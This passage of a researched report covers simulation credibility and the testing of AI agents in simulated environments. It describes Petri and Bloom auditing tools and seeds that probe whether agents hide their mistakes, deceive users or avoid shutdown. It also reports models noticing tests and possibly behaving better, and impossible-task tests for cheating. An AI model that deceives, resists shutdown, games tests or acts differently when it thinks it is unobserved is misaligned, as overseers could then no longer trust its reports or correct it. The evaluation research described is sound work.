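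The fifth condition excludes tests in which the change should have no effect, such as changing the length of a visit that never took place, because a program that ignored all changes would pass them. If no suitable test can run, Vouch withholds the answer. Vouch never checks the answer itself, so releasing an answer means only that the program passed certain tests.

### What the tests caught

Each program was tested on the questions for its own domain. Excluding questions about changed rules, there were 7,056 combinations of Claude-built program and question. The programs answered 90.0% of these, and 277 of those answers (4.4%) were wrong.

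| Check | Share of questions with a released answer | Wrong answers released | From OTF-Tools | From DEVS-Gen | From the coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform's own check | 90.0% | 277 | 243 | 34 | 0 |
| History check | 85.1% | 207 | 202 | 5 | 0 |
| General input tests | 84.9% | 205 | 200 | 5 | 0 |
| Agreement with a language model's own answer | 66.7% | 33 | 29 | 4 | 0 |
| Vouch | 80.1% | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

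The general input tests changed randomly chosen kinds of input and checked that the program reacted. They used more program runs than Vouch but removed only two more wrong answers than the history check. The targeted tests did better because of the knowledge in them, not the amount of testing.

Of the 277 wrong answers, 195 followed a change in routing probabilities, the chances that a case takes one path or another. In one question, the probabilities of the two paths after decision D2 changed to 30% and 70%, and the program had to work out when a certain loan application would finish. All six loan programs that the Claude models had built on OTF-Tools gave the recorded value, 47,253 seconds, or about 13 hours. The correct answer was 207,014 seconds, more than 57 hours.

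The probabilities never varied in the records, and the programs had ignored the new ones. Vouch detected this by checking a different application. Suppose a case takes the first path whenever its printed random number is below that path's probability. A case with the number 0.45 takes the first path if the probability is 0.6, but must switch if it falls to 0.3. Vouch found the earliest case on that run that had to switch, and all six programs left its records unchanged.

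Because so many programs shared this one fault, the drop from 207 wrong answers to 5 is weaker evidence than it looks. It shows that a test aimed at a common fault finds that fault very reliably. The researchers designed the tests using separate development questions and froze the software before running the final questions, so the tests were not fitted to the results, unlike the factory study's behavioural checks. But the development questions came from the same four domains, and Abdul-Muumin and colleagues say they don't yet know whether the tests help with faults they don't target.

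### Correct answers that Vouch withheld

Vouch also withheld 430 of the 6,075 correct answers, or 7.1%. The history check accounted for 277 of these. In another 43 cases, no suitable test could run, mostly because the change made no difference. The remaining 110 came from programs that had failed a test, often on a different case or input from the one in the question.

Some of this loss was avoidable. Once a program failed a test about removing a particular computer, Vouch rejected all its later answers about that computer, including 71 correct ones. Testing afresh for every question would have released those 71 and caught the same wrong answers, with an average of 1.92 extra program runs per question instead of 1.54. All the rule-based checks together took a median of about four seconds per question, so the time saved hardly seems worth losing correct answers.

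Vouch blocked 202 more wrong answers than the history check alone, but also 153 more correct ones. For these programs, the extra blocking is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least three-quarters as much harm as a correct one does good. That is presumably true for a hospital planning its staffing, but it might not be for someone collecting rough ideas.

### Programs with nothing to catch

Nearly all of the benefit came from OTF-Tools. The coding agent's 16 programs, written by the same two Claude models, answered 97.6% of their questions with no errors. Vouch could not improve on this, and it withheld a few correct answers. The Claude-built programs in the manufacturing domain also gave no wrong answers, and on DEVS-Gen the history check had already reduced the wrong answers to five.

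None of the sixteen programs had an error, but about one in five such programs could still give some wrong answers. Even so, the contrast suggests that how a platform builds a program matters a great deal. The reason may be that the coding agent and DEVS-Gen worked from a specification with a set input format for plans and probabilities, which made clear that these could change, while OTF-Tools programs mainly had to reproduce outcomes. If this is right, naming the inputs that people may want to change would prevent many of the errors that Vouch was built to catch.

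Vouch also helped little with very poor programs. When open-weight models built the programs, 69.6% of the answers were wrong. The history check rejected most of these programs and left 18 wrong answers. Vouch left two, but it released answers to only 4.2% of the questions.

Vouch did worst when the process had changed. In one set of questions, the document added one worker to a pool, either a third loan appraiser or a second pharmacist. The programs, written for the old rules, answered 93.9% of the questions, and 47.1% of those answers were wrong. Every program failed the history check on every run under the new rules, so Vouch withheld all the answers, including the correct ones, which slightly outnumbered the wrong ones.

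A cruder check did better here. Claude Haiku worked out its own answer from the rules and records, without a program, and the check released the program's answer only if the two matched. It answered 47.4% of the questions correctly and none incorrectly. On the main questions, however, it released 33 wrong answers and answered far fewer questions than Vouch.

When the researchers reworded the rules without changing their meaning, Vouch treated the new text as a new set of rules, repeated its tests, and released answers to 72.1% of the questions, all of them correct. The history check alone released answers to 77.5%, including 35 wrong ones.

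### Language models as judges

A language model can also judge an answer without tests written in advance. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues tried three arrangements. In the first, the judge reads the rules, the records, the program and the answer, and gives a verdict with a confidence level. In the second, it gives one verdict on a program for a whole run without seeing the question. In the third, it can also run the program freely for up to eight turns. They later added Jev, a commercial model that returns only the probability that an answer is right.

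A judge can always look safer by releasing fewer answers, so the researchers compared each judge with Vouch at the same number of released answers, keeping the ones the judge was most confident in. Each judge assessed its own set of answers from programs built by Claude.

| Judge | Answers judged | Wrong among those released by the judge | Wrong among those released by Vouch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, reading only | 2,028 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
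| Haiku, one verdict per program and run | 6,352 | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| Haiku, able to run the program | 679 | 1.4% | 0% |
| Jev | 2,028 | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Sonnet, reading only | 101 | 0% | 0% |
| Sonnet, able to run the program | 32 | 0% | 0% |

Vouch clearly beat Haiku and Jev. The comparison with Sonnet is much less certain. Sonnet made no mistakes, and as a reading-only judge with its own threshold, it released 94.1% of its sample, while Vouch released 84.2%. If that held on a larger sample, Sonnet would be the better judge. But the samples contained at most four wrong answers, and catching four out of four is compatible with a true detection rate of 40%. Three open-weight models also tied with Vouch statistically, although each let through one to three wrong answers.

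Being able to run the program made less difference than one might expect, partly because the judges often didn't run it. Haiku ran it for 41.8% of the answers and Sonnet for 11 of 50, and they judged the rest by reading. The instructions specified what to return but gave no advice on testing, so these figures show what the judges did without guidance. They might do better if told to change an input and see what changes in the output.

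### Agents that experiment on a finished model

Agents can make such comparisons when their instructions require it. In *LLM Agents Perform Controlled Experiments Using Simulation Models*, Xia, Weyrich and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on GPT-4o a model of crystallisation, a step in making medicines. People had already built the model from physical equations and calibrated it. The agents had to improve a process, for example to grow crystals with a median size of 50 micrometres.

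One agent turned the request into requirements, and a second planned the steps. A third wrote the calls to the simulation model, changing one setting at a time, and ordinary software executed them. Two more agents interpreted the graphs and wrote the report. Two senior specialists judged the results on five tasks. They considered 94% of the simulation runs appropriate, but the agents carried out only 64% of the runs the specialists thought necessary. The specialists rated the full system's correctness at 4.1 out of 5 and gave versions without the simulation model less than 3.

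Xia and colleagues also report that the simulation confirmed 76% of the agents' hypotheses. This means that the hypotheses matched the simulation's results, and they report no comparison with real crystals. In their example, the language model without the simulation suggested slower cooling to get larger crystals. In the simulation, faster cooling gave larger ones, so the full system recommended cooling even faster. An experiment in a real vessel could show which is right, but more runs of the same simulation could not. The researchers warn that a poor simulation model can mislead the agents, and they intend the system to support an engineer's judgement.

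As in a metamorphic test, the agents change one input, hold the rest fixed and compare the results. They treat the simulation model's response as information about the process, while Vouch checks the response against a rule to find out whether the program can be trusted at all.

### Who wrote the tests and the answers

People supplied that rule. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues wrote the tests themselves, one for each kind of change, although an AI coding assistant wrote some of Vouch's code. They also wrote the question templates, the software that connects Vouch to each platform, and the programs that extract names and values from the documents, which must have a fixed layout. Claude Haiku translated questions into structured requests, correctly for 449 of the 456 main questions, and none of the 277 wrong answers came from a misunderstood question.

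Simulators produced the reference answers, and Claude models had helped write the simulator for the loan and pharmacy processes. A separately started Claude model then wrote a checker from the written rules, without seeing the simulator's code. The checker and the simulator agreed on all 240 main questions about these processes, 566 other scenarios and 18 cases worked by hand. For manufacturing and IT, the original simulators agreed with a second implementation on all 216 questions. Claude-built programs might still contain the same misreading as the Claude-written reference, and the scoring couldn't detect it.

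The tests also had unusually good data. A real loan office doesn't record the random number that sent an application down one path, so nobody could say which applications must switch paths when the probabilities change. A weaker test could still check that, over many simulated applications, about 30% take the path that has a 30% chance, and a program that ignored the new probability would fail. But this wouldn't show when a particular application would finish.

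Abdul-Muumin and colleagues did not ask agents to write the tests. Agents seem well able to do so for processes like these, since language-model agents that had only the document reproduced all 24 loan and pharmacy answers in a sample, and a test such as "an absent worker starts no task" takes less work than a complete answer. An agent could probably also turn such a rule into code and run it. Choosing the right rule is the harder part when the text is ambiguous. An agent that takes "more capacity" to mean a faster clinician would write a program that halves the length of Ana's consultation and a test that requires the shorter length.

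## Using simulation as evidence that a machine is safe

Vouch released about 5,650 answers about loan offices, pharmacies and other simulated processes, and five of them were wrong. Most office managers would be happy with that error rate, which is below one in a thousand, but a self-parking car that hit somebody on one trip in a thousand would be far too dangerous to sell.

Safety questions are harder to answer by simulation than the clinic manager's question. The failures that matter are rare, so a series of real tests may contain none to compare with the simulated ones. Errors also do more harm, especially when a simulation makes an unsafe machine look safe. The most worrying situations, such as a child running out between parked cars, tend to have the least data because they seldom happen and are too dangerous to stage with real people.

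### How real tests limit a safety claim

Suppose an engineer tests a self-parking car in a simulator and in a real garage. In a matched test, the engineer sets up the same situation in both, such as the same lighting and a dummy crossing at the same moment, and records whether the car passes or fails in each. Let r be the share of real trips on which the car fails, s the share of simulated trips on which it fails, and δ the share of trips on which the two outcomes differ.

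Whenever the real car fails, the simulated car either fails too or passes. The first case can't happen more often than the simulated car fails, and the second can't happen more often than the outcomes differ. Therefore

r ≤ s + δ

The engineer can measure s very precisely because simulated trips cost almost nothing. Measuring δ takes matched tests, and every matched test needs a real car. Suppose the engineer runs 300 of them, drawing the situations at random from the conditions in which customers will use the car, and the outcomes agree every time. If the true share of disagreements were δ, the chance of 300 agreements in a row would be

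(1 − δ)³⁰⁰

This chance is 5% when δ is 0.0099. So the engineer can say with 95% confidence that δ is at most about 1%. (For other numbers of tests without a disagreement, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same answer.)

The simulated car then completes a million trips without a failure. By the same reasoning, s is at most 0.0003%, so r is at most about 1.0003%. Each bound has 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence. A billion more runs without a failure would nearly eliminate the 0.0003% but would not reduce the 1%.

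The simulated car never failed, and the real car's result matched it in all 300 tests, so the real car must have passed all 300 too. Those 300 real passes alone show, with 95% confidence, that the real car fails on at most 1% of trips, so the simulator adds nothing to the claim. A program that printed "pass" for every situation would also have matched the real results in all 300 tests.

The true failure rate may be far below 1%, but these tests can't show that. If 1,500 cars park themselves twice a day, they make about 1.1 million trips a year, and a 1% failure rate would mean about 11,000 failures. The engineer would need three million matched tests without a disagreement to get δ below one in a million, and that many successful real tests would support the same claim without a simulator.

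One disagreement among the 300 tests would raise the bound on δ to about 1.6%. If the engineer then adjusted the simulator to reproduce that case, the tests would become calibration data, as Oreskes and colleagues warned, and the adjusted simulator would need new tests.

### Arguments that go beyond the matched tests

The engineer can get a tighter bound by concentrating on dangerous situations. Suppose somebody steps in front of the car on one trip in 1,000. The engineer stages this 300 times with a dummy, and the simulator agrees with reality every time. Disagreements then occur in at most 1% of these situations, or on one in 100,000 of all trips. This bound is a thousand times lower than the previous one, but it relies on two assumptions that the tests didn't check. The first is that people step out no more often than assumed. The second is that the simulator is also right about the other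 999 trips, on which the car might, for example, fail to see a low chain across a parking space.

Knowledge of how the car works can help too. A car that travels at speed v, reacts after a delay t and then brakes with a constant deceleration a stops within

vt + v²/(2a)

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) limits cars to 30 km/h (8.3 metres per second) while they park themselves. With a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the car needs about 10 metres to stop. Because this law of motion is so well established, the engineer only has to measure the delay and the braking to trust the simulator for many combinations of speed and distance. But on a wet, painted floor the deceleration might be only 3 metres per second squared, and the car would need almost 16 metres. So somebody has to justify the assumption that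 the measurements cover the floors where customers will park.

No comparable law predicts whether the car's camera will recognise a child in a dark coat. The simulator's result depends on how it draws coats, shadows and camera noise, so an engineer has much less reason to trust it beyond the situations tested. Metamorphic tests are only a partial substitute. They can check that the simulated car needs more room to stop from a higher speed, but not that it needs 10 metres.

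Simulation is much better at finding failures than at ruling them out. If the simulated car hits a dummy, the engineer can set up the same situation in the garage. If the real car also hits the dummy, the test has confirmed the failure, however inaccurate the simulator is in other respects.

### When simulation saves real tests

Simulation can also replace a lot of real testing when failures are common and disagreements are few. Suppose a warehouse robot often drops what it picks up. In 100,000 simulated attempts, it drops the item 28% of the time. The engineer runs 300 matched tests and finds 12 disagreements. Nine attempts (3%) failed only in reality, and three (1%) failed only in the simulator. The corrected estimate of the real failure rate is therefore

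28% + 3% − 1% = 30%

The 95% margin of error is about 2.3 percentage points. Without the simulator, the 300 real outcomes would give a margin of 5.2 points, and the engineer would need about 1,570 real tests to reduce it to 2.3.

The simulator helps here because the engineer only has to estimate how often it is wrong, and it is wrong much less often than the robot fails. If the robot dropped only one item in a thousand, a simulator that was wrong in 4% of cases would be useless for this calculation, and the engineer would do better to count only real failures.

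### A robot tested inside a video model

A learned simulator gets its behaviour from training data instead of hand-written equations of motion. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) compares one with more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot. The team, at Google DeepMind, built the simulator by further training Veo 2, the company's video generator, on recordings of robots. It takes the current images from four cameras and the planned movements of the arms, and generates the images the cameras would record next.

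The policies being tested are neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements. In the simulator, the policy outputs a movement, Veo generates the resulting images, and the policy uses those images to output the next movement. Each simulated trial lasts eight seconds. In the main comparison, eight versions of a policy attempted five tasks, such as putting grapes into a particular compartment of a box. The tasks covered 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and some instructions had spelling mistakes or were in another language. People judged whether each attempt had succeeded.

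The simulator ranked the policies accurately, and its success rates rose and fell with the real ones. But its rates were lower, so anyone who took them literally would have underestimated the robots.

The researchers also tested unfamiliar scenes, using an image generator to change the background, add a small or large soft toy, or replace the object the robot had to move. They then rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that a new object would reduce success the most and the toys the least. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because there were only four kinds of change, and four pairs of unrelated numbers would have a correlation at least that high about 7% of the time.

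Neither rankings nor correlations reveal δ. If a simulator put every policy's success rate exactly 20 percentage points too low, the correlation between simulated and real success rates would be 1, but the simulator would be wrong on at least 20% of trials. Accurate rankings help a developer decide which of eight policies to improve, but a safety claim depends on how often the simulated robot passes a test that the real one fails. Even a simulator that is too pessimistic on average can miss some of those failures.

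Choromanski and colleagues also used the simulator to look for dangerous behaviour. They generated scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous request, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro filtered out unsuitable ones. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand next to it. It also closed a laptop when asked, even though a pair of scissors was in the way. The researchers recreated these scenes with props, and the real robot made the same mistakes. This confirms that the policy had these faults, but a handful of examples can't show how many other faults the simulator missed.

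The video model sometimes made an object appear from nowhere, and it had trouble with contact between the gripper and small objects. These errors could matter a great deal for safety, since most injuries from a robot arm would involve contact. The eight-second limit also excludes any danger that takes longer to develop. The researchers mention that Wayve, a driving software company, has built a similar learned simulator for testing automated driving.

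People still supplied much of the evidence. They operated robots by remote control for 12 months to produce training data for the policies, rebuilt the edited scenes and scored the videos. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (Lai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers build tests for robots, concludes that automation often shifts the work to validation and auditing instead of removing it. The survey also found that people remained central to safety review.

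### Rules for medical devices

A manufacturer applying to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a medical device in the United States can use simulation to support its application, for example by calculating the stresses in an implant. The FDA's final guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), recommends how manufacturers should show that a simulation model is credible. It covers models based on physics, known mechanisms or other first principles.

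The draft set out nine steps and drew heavily on V&V 40, a standard of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), according to *Computational modeling and simulation* (Mezher, 2022). Under V&V 40, a manufacturer states the question that the model should help answer and the model's context of use, meaning its exact role in answering that question. The manufacturer then assesses the risk of relying on the model, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how much harm a wrong decision could do. A simulation that only helps engineers choose which implant to test in the laboratory needs less supporting evidence than one that replaces the laboratory test.

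V&V 40 thus ties the amount of evidence to the consequences of an error, unlike the factory study's margins of 5% and 15%. But manufacturers don't always do this. Lenz (2022), in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, quotes the FDA's complaint that submissions "often lack a clear rationale" for considering a model credible in its context of use.

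### Rules for automated vehicles

The European Union has more detailed requirements for simulations of fully automated vehicles. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), a manufacturer that uses simulation to support an application for approval must give the authority a "simulation handbook". Among other things, the manufacturer must do the following:

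| Subject | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|
| Purpose | State what the tests are for, and the model's assumptions and limits |
| Data | Document the measurements behind calibration and validation, and their quality |
| Verification | Test the code, estimate numerical errors and look for inputs that produce unrealistic behaviour |
| Sensitivity | Find the parameters that affect the results most |
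| Validation | Compare the model with the real world and justify the permitted difference |
| Uncertainty | Estimate the uncertainty from inputs, parameters and structure, and add safety margins where necessary |
| Staff | Show that the people who validate and use the model are competent |
| Versions | Keep every version that produced data for certification |

The regulation suggests comparing different model structures for the same system where possible. Comparing the two possible friction laws for the drive train could have revealed a difference that the client's measurements did not.

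The regulation sets no general figure for accuracy or for the number of matched tests. The manufacturer chooses how far the simulation may differ from reality and has to justify that choice. A single figure would hardly suit both a tyre model and a camera model, but without one, much depends on how critically the authority reads the justification. The authority may also carry out physical tests of the complete simulation system, which gives it evidence independent of the manufacturer.

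The manufacturer must choose enough validation scenarios to ensure that the simulation performs the same way in scenarios outside the validated set. The δ bound cannot ensure this, and neither can agreement in any number of validated scenarios without an argument about mechanism, like the one about stopping distances.

The regulation is still in force, and the March 2026 amendment with the 30 km/h limit left its simulation requirements unchanged. According to the amendment, manufacturers could previously register no more than 1,500 fully automated vehicles of one type a year in the EU, and the Commission is lifting this limit for automated valet parking first. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) covers automated valet parking in vehicles produced in unlimited numbers. Rare failures matter more in larger fleets. If each car parks twice a day, a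 failure on one trip in a million happens about once a year in a fleet of 1,500 cars and about twice a week in a fleet of 150,000.

The United Nations adopted its first rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) says that the automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must demonstrate its safety through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, and their simulation tools must meet credibility criteria. Manufacturers must also keep monitoring the vehicles after sale. UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after adoption.

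The UN adopted two parallel texts so that countries with different approval systems could use the rules. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts relied more on the manufacturer's safety management, its overall safety argument and monitoring in use than on strict tests with pass marks. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the draft also required regular internal and external audits of the manufacturer's safety management. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in September 2026 a UN working party was discussing a revised guide to interpreting the rules.

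In *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, London reads the draft as requiring manufacturers to document errors and explain any differences between simulated and real results, without prescribing how detailed the simulator must be. He thinks the draft gives no accuracy threshold because simulation quality is hard to measure, and he mentions an industry group that is trying to agree on measures. London works for a company that sells driving simulators, so he has an interest in the demand for accurate ones.

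Monitoring after sale can provide far more evidence than matched tests. If 150,000 cars each park twice a day, they park about 110 million times a year, which is enough to reveal failures that no test programme would find. But this evidence arrives only after customers have been exposed to the risk, and it doesn't count in a simulator's favour unless somebody reconstructs the incidents and checks whether the simulator would have predicted them.

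### Models that AI builds or validates

Whether the FDA guidance applies to a model depends on what the model contains, not on who wrote it. As worded, it would cover physical equations that an agent programmed. It does not apply to standalone machine-learning or AI models, as MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions* points out, so a device maker could not rely on it for a learned simulator like the one based on Veo.

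The EU's simulation requirements don't mention AI-built models either, but they apply to any simulation model that supports the approval of an automated vehicle. A manufacturer could presumably use an agent to build one if the model met the same standards as one built by human engineers. The manufacturer would also have to explain why it trusted the agent, because the regulation requires such an explanation for outside products the simulation relies on.

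The requirement for competent staff is harder to apply to an automated validator. The regulation requires manufacturers to document how they train and assess the people who validate a model, on the grounds that people who understand its limits are less likely to misuse it. An agent has no comparable training record. A manufacturer could report the agent's success rate on earlier models, but that rate would be useful only if those models resembled the new one and somebody had checked them against reality.

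Agents can also make it harder to justify a model's assumptions, because some may be software defaults that nobody chose or logged, like the assumption that the fluids in JutulGPT's reservoir are compressible. If a driving simulator had such a default for the grip of a wet floor, the handbook might omit it, and an authority relying on the handbook would have no reason to ask about it.

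## Testing AI systems in environments that AI systems built

Suppose a clinic wants a language-model agent to answer patients' messages and move their appointments. Before the agent deals with real patients, the manager wants to know whether it would hide its own mistakes. So an engineer invents a scenario in which the agent has promised two patients the same slot, the receptionist asks what went wrong, and the agent has a tool for editing the booking log. Another language model plays the receptionist, the patients are fictional, and the log is a few lines of text. Afterward, a scorer reads the conversation and decides whether the agent lied.

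Such a test is a simulation. The source system is the agent working in the real clinic, and the scenario and scoring rules make up the experimental frame. As in Google DeepMind's tests with Veo, the system under test is real but its surroundings are simulated. The surroundings don't have to be accurate in every detail. A log with only 20 entries may do no harm, but the test fails if the agent can tell that the receptionist isn't a person and behaves better as a result.

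### From an idea to a score

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source tool that gives most of the testing work to two language models, an auditor and a judge. The auditor sets up the scenario and talks to the target, which is the language model under test. The judge then scores the transcript.

A person first decides what to look for and writes a seed instruction, usually a short paragraph. In one of Anthropic's seeds, the auditor plays a partner in a wealth management firm who asks the target, an AI adviser, for portfolio recommendations. The client files show that the adviser will get new instructions the next day, favouring risky investments that earn the firm higher fees. The auditor writes the target's system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a language model), invents its tools and plays the partner. Whenever the target uses a tool, the auditor makes up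 the result. If the target refuses a request, the auditor can undo the last few messages and try another approach.

The judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on each of 36 qualities, such as deception of the user. It must quote the relevant passages first, because Anthropic found that this made it less likely to invent details. People sort the transcripts by score, read the most interesting ones and revise the seeds.

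*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool to Petri that measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. Bloom doesn't let the auditor undo messages. Its main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10. Petri's scores don't work as rates because many of its seeds aren't meant to provoke the behaviour being measured.

| Task | Petri | Bloom |
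|---|---|---|
| Choosing the behaviour | A person | A person |
| Writing the scenario | A person outlines it and the auditor adds details | A language model, from a person's description of the behaviour |
| Playing users and tools | The auditor | A language model |
| Scoring | The judge | A judge, then a second one that reports on the whole set |
| Human checks | Reading high-scoring transcripts, revising seeds | Reading sample conversations before the full run |

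In October 2025, Anthropic found that language models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios but good at varying one that a person had written. Bloom relies more on language models, but Gupta and colleagues describe checking sample conversations as the most hands-on part of the work. The tools still save a lot of time. The Petri team had spent more than an afternoon building one experiment, and recreating it with Petri took about 15 minutes.

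Anthropic has since handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, so that no AI developer controls it. The current version, *Inspect Petri*, comes with more than 170 ready-made seeds.

### Keeping track of an environment

In these tests, a language model often has to stand in for software. Suppose a clinic's agent moves a patient named Ben from a 10:00 appointment to 10:30. A real booking system would free the old slot, fill the new one, correct Ben's record, log the change and update the last-modified time. A language model playing the booking system can easily reply that the appointment has moved. But if it doesn't free the old slot, the schedule will show Ben twice, and a judge may blame the agent for the double booking.

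*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models get such changes right. It used 400 tool calls from 167 small environments, such as a system for managing investment funds. An automated system called EnvScaler had written the environments as Python programs, so Liu and colleagues could run each call to get the correct result. A result counts as correct if it matches what the program does, which may differ from what a real fund's software would do.

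For each tool call, seven language models received the tool's code and the complete state of the environment before the call. They had to predict the tool's reply and list every change to the state. The table shows how often the resulting state exactly matched the program's.

| Changes to the state | Calls | Seven language models | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99–100% | 99% |
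| 1 | 25 | 36–72% | 80% |
| 2 | 25 | 8–28% | 36% |
| 3 | 50 | 24–36% | 44% |
| 4 | 50 | 6–30% | 40% |
| 5 | 50 | 0–4% | 2% |
| 6 | 50 | 0–8% | 8% |
| 7 to 12 | 50 | 4–28% | 12% |

The seven language models almost always recognised when nothing would change, but when something did change, even the best got only 23% of the states right. Their scores rise again in the last row because some long lists of changes are easy, such as marking ten consecutive dates as unavailable. Letting the models reason before answering hardly helped. The seven included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models had replaced by autumn 2026, so current language models may do better.

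Exact matching also makes some failures look worse than they are. About a quarter of the failures with three or more changes involved a value such as a clock time, which nobody can predict without running the program. A timestamp that is half a minute off in a booking log would rarely invalidate a safety test.

Other errors could easily mislead a judge about an agent's behavior. One call submitted three wildlife sightings, and three of the language models rejected it because of supposedly invalid latitudes, such as 38.75, which is valid. Another model rejected the sightings as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart. An agent that kept trying to submit the sightings might look stubborn or careless to a judge.

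The agent would often have no way to notice an error. Four of the seven language models still gave an exactly correct reply at least half the time when they got three or more changes wrong. The clinic's agent would read that Ben's appointment had moved and have no reason to check the old slot.

Liu and colleagues propose a remedy called constraint-driven simulation. At every step, the language model receives the current state and the tool's rules, so it doesn't have to remember them from the conversation. The seven language models already had this help, and the best of them still got only 42.3% of all 400 states right. The last column gives the results for a small model that Liu and colleagues trained on 6,230 examples from other environments. It got 45.3% right, though the difference may be due to chance. When it replaced the larger models in EnvScaler, costs fell by more than 90% and 204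 new environments passed the quality filter instead of 191. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the filter resembles the training data, which makes this check partly circular.

Petri's auditor has a somewhat different task because it invents the environment as it goes along. It can get a state wrong only by contradicting its own earlier messages, but staying consistent is probably harder without code or a full list of the state.

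### Running the environment or improvising it

If a tool's code exists, as it does in EnvSimBench, running it is the surest way to get the right state. Having a model improvise the state makes more sense when nobody has written the code, or when running it would have real-world effects.

| | Environment run as code | Environment improvised by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| State after several changes | Always follows the program | Often wrong |
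| Action nobody planned for | Returns an error | Gets a plausible reply |
| Repeating a test | Can start from an identical state | Details vary between runs |
| Checking the outcome | Software can inspect the final state | The judge has only the transcript |
| Effects outside the test | Possible if isolation fails | None, because the tool results are only text |
| Adding a scenario | Takes programming | Takes a paragraph |

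Gupta and colleagues advise against using Bloom when the result depends on whether code really works, or when two versions of a test must differ by exactly one word. Some newer tools combine the two approaches. Dish, an add-on to Petri, runs the target inside the harness it would have in deployment. According to Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri*, the harness supplies the system prompt and the tools, so the auditor no longer has to write them. The auditor still designs the scenario and leads the conversation.

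Improvised tests are so easy to run that people can't read all the results. In the first Petri study, each of 14 target models had 555 conversations, for a total of 7,770 transcripts. At ten minutes each, reading them would take about 1,300 hours. Language models therefore do most of the reading, and somebody has to check how well they do it.

According to Lai and colleagues, whose survey found the same shift in tests for robots, the builders of a test have to check that it covers more than the easiest cases, that people agree on what counts as success, and that its contents haven't leaked into training data. They also have to track versions and repair faults that appear after release. Few papers report budgets or working hours, so the survey compares kinds of cost without adding them up, and we can't tell from it whether automation raises or lowers the total. Lai and colleagues also warn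 that a well-maintained test built with ordinary scripts may be more reliable than a poorly checked one built by agents.

### When the target recognises the test

A target that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. In 2025, improvised tests contained many clues that they were tests. Some of Petri's conversations contained dates from 2024, although the target's training data extended past then. Anthropic found that the word "curious" was 233 times as frequent in the auditor's messages as in those of human users. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test often enough that Anthropic considered some of its misbehaviour scores slightly too low. Gupta and colleagues tested 16 language models, of which three Claude models and Grok 4 repeatedly said that they might be in a test.

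One response is to remove the clues that a scenario is a test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a classifier that reads each of the auditor's messages before the target does and sends implausible ones back for rewriting. The researchers also revised the seeds by hand, for example by adding names and places so that the auditor had less to invent. Together, the two changes reduced the rate at which Claude models mentioned being in a test by a median of 47%. The classifier alone reduced it by 37% and the new seeds alone by 22%.

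These figures count only what the targets wrote, and a target may recognise a test without mentioning it. The researchers had revised the seeds specifically to make targets mention being tested less often. They expect that unspoken recognition fell too, but have no firm evidence of how much.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, used a measure that doesn't depend on what the target writes. They showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 a transcript of a test next to one of real use and asked it to pick out the test. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would choose wrongly half the time. With ordinary Petri tests of programming, it chose wrongly in 4.6% of comparisons. When the auditor could use real system prompts, tool definitions and code, this rose to 32.8%. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes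 a similar effort, in which the institute extended Petri to simulate a coding agent at work inside an AI company.

Real materials helped much less when the scenario itself was strange. In one test, the target learned that somebody was about to shut it down and had a chance to prevent it. Even after Kissane and colleagues rewrote the scenario and added real materials, it passed for real use in only 19.3% of comparisons. But real conversations can look like tests too. Sonnet 4.5 judged real harmful requests less realistic than ordinary programming sessions. When Kissane and colleagues gave it and Claude Haiku 4.5 such requests, they remarked on being in a test about 1% of the time. So a test of harmful behaviour may look suspicious even if its designers made no mistakes.

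It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a target's behaviour. The programming tests in the study set an impossible task and checked whether the target cheated. Sonnet 4.5 didn't cheat significantly more or less often when the tests looked more real. This is mildly reassuring about cheating by Sonnet 4.5, but a target may only change its behaviour once it is almost certain that nobody is testing it, and two-thirds of the improved tests still looked like tests.

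Greater realism can also make a test less effective. In the revised Petri scenarios, several targets took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. The researchers read the transcripts and found that some targets had missed the bait, which now appeared later and among ordinary material. A judge would give the same low score to a target that noticed the bait and didn't act on it as to one that never noticed it.

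### When the judge is wrong

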